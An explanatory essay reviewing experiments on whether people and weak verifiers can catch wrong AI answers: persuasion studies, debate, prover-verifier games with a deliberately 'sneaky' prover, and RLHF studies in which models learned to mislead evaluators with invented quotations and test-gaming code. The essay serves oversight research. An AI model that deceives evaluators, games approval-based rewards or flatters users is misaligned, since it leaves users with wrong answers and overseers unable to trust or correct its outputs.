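The students had been least sure of their own answers to the questions in the fifth conversation, which made them easy to persuade. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser instead tried to talk students out of correct answers they were, on average, 95% confident in. The adviser, which could explain its answer and respond to questions, still changed their minds in 42% of conversations, compared with 17% for other students who saw only a one-line message from the AI saying that the wrong answer was correct.

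But conversation can also help people recognise the truth. Students' first conversations with the adviser, before it had a track record, were about questions on which they had been very confident. Those who disagreed with it came round 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues think this is because people who know little about a question have no way to detect a falsehood. The same is probably true of novices reading plain explanations.

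GPT-4.5's task in these experiments was to persuade, so the results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so participants' willingness to be persuaded doesn't fully explain GPT-4.5's persuasiveness.

The results suggest that, however an explanation is worded, people need to find out soon afterwards whether the advice was right if they are to adjust their trust. Someone who asks an AI system for directions gets this feedback within minutes, but someone who asks whether to have an operation may never get it. An organisation that relies on novice evaluators could provide it by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows and telling evaluators how they did.

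### Arguments for both answers

An evaluator who can't find the flaw in an explanation might still recognise it if someone else points it out. Two-sided explanations are based on this idea, as is debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Debate should work if true answers are easier than false ones to defend against an informed opponent.

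The case against an answer is not always very informative. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the AI answered the integral problem correctly, but the model still had to argue against the answer. It wrote that the symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that anyone who forgot to halve a quantity would get a different result. These were mistakes a person could make, but the model didn't find any in the answer itself. A careful reader might take such a weak case as a sign that the answer is right, but a novice may notice only that there are objections and become warier of right answers too.

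In an early experiment on debate, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short arguments for competing answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates. Their judges couldn't read the passage the questions were about, but the debaters could read and quote it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for debate, with language models as the debaters. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of that work, judges agreed more with a single adviser when it was a stronger model, which made their verdicts less accurate.

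The verified quotations may be part of the reason these debates worked, since they gave judges something other than the arguments to rely on, as in the fact-checking experiment. The comparison was also easy to win, because the single adviser was wrong half the time. Most AI systems that people consult are right much more often than that and choose for themselves which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues know of no public test in which a method of oversight has beaten this more realistic kind of advice with human judges and a leading model.

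Their own first experiment, with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, is a partial test. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

However, reading both arguments helped people specifically when the model was wrong. It also made them less inclined to follow the model. On average, talking to the model roughly tripled the odds they gave its answer, compared with about a fivefold increase for the other participants. The benefit on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication, but it is consistent with the lower false acceptance rate for two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment. People who read both arguments were also less well calibrated, because the model was usually right and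 those who trusted it more gave probabilities closer to the truth.

A benefit that appears only when the AI is wrong is easy to miss in an overall score. Suppose an AI system is wrong 5% of the time and two-sided explanations help people reject an additional 20% of its wrong answers. If nothing else changes, people's overall accuracy rises by only one percentage point.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, combined useful information from several questions, or both. As with Theta's explanations, contradictions let non-experts catch errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that this will not work against a model that is wrong but consistent, or skilled at deception.

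### Confidence that grows with checking

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test the answer.

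The list didn't help, since participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about as often as GPT-4 itself. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time, and the best two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but GPT-4's answers and explanations don't seem to have added much to what people could find on their own.

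Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that finding support for any claim in the explanation made participants more confident in the answer.

In one question, for example, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 broke both translations into parts and gave the English for each, as a plain-language rule would require. It explained that "ca lo mronunsla mi" means "At the funeral, I". A participant could look this up and confirm it, but both translations begin with those words, so it is no reason to prefer either. The answer depends only on whether "klaku" or "krixa" is the right word for crying.

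Spelling out more steps therefore has a drawback, because it gives readers more true statements to confirm. A plain explanation would be safer if it identified the claim the answer depends on. In the lung patient's case, this is the claim that the air under the skin comes from the part of the lung the surgeon would remove. GPT-4 similarly marked some of the research questions it listed as high priority, but experts thought only about half of those would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

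In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI answers with either technical or plain explanations and scored their verdicts, which would be the obvious test of a plain-language rule. The experiments above vary whether there is an explanation, what kind it is or whether it is correct. Experiments that do vary the wording, such as Cruz and Lombrozo's work on jargon, measure how satisfying people find an explanation or how much they agree with it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for a language model's explanations, but their participants were physicians.

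The nearest match is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a series of experiments in which an AI system helped people find the way out of a maze. One experiment varied how hard the explanations were to understand by showing the AI's route either as a highlighted path on the maze or as directions in words ("left, left, up, right, down"). Based on their previous experiment, the researchers expected people to follow fewer wrong suggestions when the explanations were easier to understand. They reasoned that people skip checking when it takes too much effort, so an explanation that makes checking easier should lead them to check more.

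This is a good argument for plain language where effort is the only obstacle, since anyone can see whether a highlighted path runs through a wall. But plain wording can expose only the errors that a layperson would recognise. In the skin experiment, laypeople lacked the knowledge to judge a mole even though the explanation was easy to read, and the explanation made them accept more wrong diagnoses.

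A proper test would use a fixed set of AI answers, half of them wrong, and an expert would first mark where each wrong explanation fails. Some participants would get the technical version. Others would get a version with technical terms replaced by everyday words, a shortened version, or one with the missing steps filled in, so that the effect of each change could be measured separately. Researchers could then use the expert's marks to see which flaws survived each rewrite and to calculate the share k in the break-even calculation. The wrong answers should include some errors that a layperson could recognise and some that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

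The test would need to be much larger than Palod and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would need about 800 judgments of wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false acceptance rate from 54% to 47%. If each participant judged four wrong answers, that would take about 200 people per version, and somewhat more if some people are generally more trusting than others.

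## Experiments that train models to be easy to check

In the experiments so far, people judged explanations that already existed. An AI developer can also use people's verdicts as a training reward, so that a model learns to write whatever gets its answers accepted. For example, a developer could train a model on novices' ratings of plain explanations. The model could then earn a higher reward by making its answers easier to check, but also by making them more convincing.

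A formula shows why the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. If p is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and H and F are again the shares of correct and wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, the evaluator accepts this share of all answers:

pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose p is 60%, H is 70% and F is 50%, so that the evaluator accepts 62% of the answers. If clearer explanations raise H to 90%, acceptance rises to 74%. If more persuasive explanations instead raise F to 80%, acceptance also rises to 74%. A developer who counts only acceptances would reward both changes equally, although the first makes the evaluator better at telling right answers from wrong ones and the second makes the evaluator worse at it. Training can also raise p, but not easily when the problems are too hard for the model, and in that case persuasion may be the quickest way to a higher reward.

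### A game between a large model and a small one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward clarity without rewarding persuasion. They trained a large language model, the "prover", to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a form that a much smaller model, the "verifier", could check. The verifier stood in for a human evaluator who knows less than the AI system. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the prover's original training used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

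They wanted the pair to have two properties adapted from the theory of interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution, and v the verifier's verdict, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

- Completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

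Completeness means that the model is always right and H is 100%. Soundness means that F is zero even when an equally capable model is trying to deceive the verifier. Soundness is much stricter than a low false acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes, because a single wrong solution that fools the verifier violates it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in the classical theory the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Small language models and people don't do that, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for approximate versions of both properties.

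Each round of training began by teaching the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The training data contained equal numbers of each, taken from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one.

The prover then practised on a separate set of problems, with a randomly chosen role for each. In the "helpful" role it had to solve the problem correctly. In the "sneaky" role its instructions were to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, while keeping the explanation detailed and coherent. A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for the batch of solutions that the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. The reward was:

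- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role;
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or below.

A solution in the helpful role that scored 0.5 above average therefore received a reward of 0.5 if it was correct and -0.5 if it was wrong. This reward separates H from F. A persuasive wrong solution is rewarded only in the sneaky role, and the next verifier trains on it, so a trick that works in one round is less likely to work in the next.

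Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this game, a stable outcome exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Soundness is necessary because, if the verifier accepted even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover would get more reward by using it, and the verifier would lose accuracy. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach the stable outcome.

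Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that did not fit its helpful or sneaky role. With this reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so even a very small model could tell them apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style of wrong solutions instead of their errors.

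### How well people could check the solutions

To find out whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The contractors made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. In one problem, they had to find the total weight of a container of animals, working out most of the animals' weights by comparison with a pink frog.

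For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less heavily trained ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which is where people most need to be able to check.

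The game between prover and verifier prevented this. The contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The training therefore preserved but did not improve legibility as the model became more accurate.

In an example from the last round, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The solution goes through these facts one at a time, calculating Shawna's age (3 × 3 = 9) and then her father's (5 × 9 = 45). The starting model's solution uses equally simple words but does not show which fact each calculation came from.

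Models trained to be easy to check were less accurate than models trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method achieved about half the improvement of training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracy of about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the correctness-only model.

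Whether the legible model is worth using despite its lower accuracy depends on how much better people become at catching errors. Out of 100 answers, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong and the legible one gets 40 wrong. People who use the legible model must therefore have half the false acceptance rate to accept the same number of wrong answers. The contractors came close to that if their false acceptances followed the same pattern as their errors overall, so on this rough estimate they would have accepted about as many wrong answers from either model. The case for the legible model is stronger if an AI system might be trying to mislead people, because its accuracy on test problems is then a weaker guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

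The tax may also be smaller than it looks. The prover had to solve the problem and explain its answer in the same text, so training it to write readable text may have interfered with its problem-solving. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

### What the experiment leaves open

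Grade-school mathematics is unusually easy to check. The 45-second limit stood in for a lack of expertise, but the contractors could probably have solved most of the problems with more time, whereas more time would not teach a layperson to judge a mole. The method also needs many problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues add that it suits only subjects in which people can justify a conclusion in words. Their counterexample is recognising a face, which is easy to do but hard to explain, much like the paediatrician's judgment that a baby looks ill.

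The evidence on deception is weaker than the evidence on honest solutions. Kirchner and colleagues report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with ten contractors that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The main study used no sneaky solutions. It is therefore unclear how sound the method is with human evaluators, that is, how often they would accept wrong solutions from a model trained to fool them.

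OpenAI's examples show how such solutions change with training. In the first round, a sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father contains the error 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, the sneaky solution gives Aliya's age as 3, Shawna's as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is correct, and the only mistake is making Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times. Both solutions are in plain language. A reader can catch the later mistake by going back to the question, but not by looking for a gap in the argument.

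The verifier's ability also mattered. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions filled with sentences like "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels." When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have solved both problems, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, which would make its verdicts useless as a reward. Novices who rate explanations of medical diagnoses may often be in that position.

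Even successful training doesn't guarantee anything about a particular answer. A patient with one answer from an AI system can't rely on the system's answers being easier to check on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts prover-verifier games, which have mainly been used to train models, with systems in which a fixed verifier checks each answer at the time of use.

### A separate model to translate the answer

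Kim and Lee followed up on the suggestion to divide the work between two models. A "solver" learned only to get the right answer. A "translator" then received the problem and the solver's solution and learned to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it. As in the earlier game, the translator had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's final answer, and in the sneaky role, it had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

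| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain, similar to Kirchner and colleagues' method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so there was almost no legibility tax. Even the solver's accuracy is low for grade-school mathematics because the models were small and old. The comparison with the older method may also be unfair. Kim and Lee point out that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main reason for its poor score.

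A translator that copies the solver's final answer will be as accurate as the solver, so the table does not show whether the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people.

"Faithful" here means only that the final answer stays the same. If the solver reaches 45 by a lucky guess and the translator writes a correct argument for 45, the translation counts as faithful even though it does not describe how the solver got there. Kirchner and colleagues likewise separate legibility from explaining how a model reasoned. In mathematics this does little harm, because a valid proof shows that the answer is right however anyone found it. But a short medical explanation is not a proof, and patients have to take some of it on trust. If the AI system recommended lung surgery because it confused two conditions,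 and the translator supplied a sensible-sounding reason of its own, the patient would lose the chance to notice the confusion. Nguyen had the same worry about experts who invent reasons for the public record.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator must then write a convincing argument for the wrong answer, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this gives the faithful and sneaky translators the same job. The reward they used in practice discouraged this only slightly. Highly convincing translations of wrong answers earned less than moderately convincing ones, but unconvincing translations earned least of all. The reward therefore didn't encourage the translator to make the solver's mistake easy to see, and spotting it depended on the verifier.

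A plain-language translator for novices should instead aim to preserve the solver's reasoning, including its mistakes. Training could reward the translator when readers find a mistake that an expert has already marked. Kim and Lee probably used final-answer matching because it is much easier to automate.

### What happens when only approval counts

Kirchner and colleagues also ran their game without roles, rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier. They called this "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming for it. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

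The collapse happens because the reward doesn't include correctness, so correct solutions get a higher reward only as long as the verifier can tell them from wrong ones. Any real verifier overrates some wrong solutions, and a model that tries thousands of variations will eventually find them. After each round, Kirchner and colleagues added the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Verifiers generally took longer to fool in later rounds, and eventually some of the larger ones were not fooled before the test ended. People's judgments did not improve significantly, although that result comes from the same flawed pilot study. Retraining the verifier also required known answers, which developers often lack when they train a model on human approval.

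Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has this weakness, because it trains the main model to score well with a "reward model" that predicts people's ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how one kind of bias among raters can produce a reward that favours agreeing with the user over being correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people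 mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Incorrect verdicts overall, before → after |
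|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues summarise these results as rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points in false positives, meaning wrong outputs that people accept. The models' actual correctness barely changed.

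Before training, the model's arguments on the reading questions sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented more believable quotations and statistics. This is worrying because contradictions were one of the few things that helped non-experts catch wrong answers in earlier experiments.

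On the programming task, training made the model's output less clear. Its incorrect programs had a more complicated structure, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Training for approval can therefore make text easier or harder to read, depending on which evaluators are more likely to approve.

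### A dispute about the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they had no way to reward correct answers. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which Chandna and colleagues estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve only by sounding more convincing. In the programming task, the code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones.

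Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they provided the full passage, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They found no evidence that the model was learning to exploit the reward in this corrected version.

Chandna and colleagues' evidence is partial because they corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the model still did not show the original pattern of earning more reward while becoming less accurate. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model or its instructions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval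 can teach models to mislead, but they dispute how far Wen and colleagues' results apply to ordinary training.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward models, since a hurried rater may not read 5,000 words to check one answer, but a weaker defence of hiding most of it from the model that had to answer. An appendix to the original paper lists what the reward models saw, without the passage, but the main text calls the training "standard". In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who also include Fluri, argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

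The size of the increase in false acceptances is therefore a poor guide to the effect of normal training. But a reward model without the passage is somewhat like a novice evaluator, who can read an argument about a diagnosis but lacks the medical knowledge to check it. If such people supply the ratings, a developer can't fix the problem by correcting the code. When Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers, and false acceptances rose much less. This again suggests that the danger comes from rewarding approval when the people or models giving it can't tell what is right.

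### Why easy to check is not the same as easy to read

Legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check an output and spot its errors, depends on more than wording. The table gives an example of each combination, as seen by a patient without medical training.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "You were due for this test in March, and it is now June, so you are late." | "Your mole has an uneven border, so it may be cancer." |
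| Technical | "Serum potassium is 6.1 mmol/L and the laboratory's upper limit is 5.1, so the result is high." | "Resection of emphysematous parenchyma reduces the alveolar air leak into subcutaneous tissue." |

A patient can compare the potassium figures with the laboratory's printout without knowing what potassium does. Rewriting the sentence as "there is too much of a certain salt in your blood" would make it easier to read but harder to check, because it removes the numbers. The difference between being easy to read and being easy to check can be even greater in subjects with formal proofs, where a computer program may be able to check every line of a proof that hardly anyone can read.

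Researchers also disagree on what legibility means. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that some define it by how well a weak verifier can reject bad answers, and others by whether a person can read and follow the text. The sneaky solutions about Shawna's father would do well by the second definition.

Roytburg and colleagues proposed another measure. They gave small models increasingly long opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. Across 12 openly available models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less helpful reasoning. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but there were clear exceptions to the pattern, such as the third most accurate model, which ranked first.

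Short reasoning was not the most helpful. One model wrote about 690 tokens (pieces of words) per problem and ranked seventh, while another wrote more than eight times as much and ranked second. The longer texts were also more repetitive, which could tire a human reader. A plain-language rule that requires explanations to be brief but include every step creates the same conflict.

The measure uses only reasoning that led to correct answers, so it alone can't show whether a reader would catch a wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also tested small models as checkers. More helpful reasoning was associated with better checking in mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts. This is likely because a reader can check a calculation from what is on the page, but needs outside knowledge to check a claim about how the lungs work. Success with grade-school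 mathematics may therefore not carry over to medicine or law, where novice evaluators most need help.

A developer could still train a translator for novices directly, by showing them a mixture of right and wrong answers in plain language and rewarding the translator for a large gap between H and F rather than for overall acceptance. That would remove the incentive to make wrong answers persuasive, but it would still require known answers during training. Readers might also learn to rely on a feature of style that happened to accompany wrong answers, as the verifier probably did when the two provers wrote differently. To check for this, the developer would have to test readers on answers from a model that imitates the style of the right ones.
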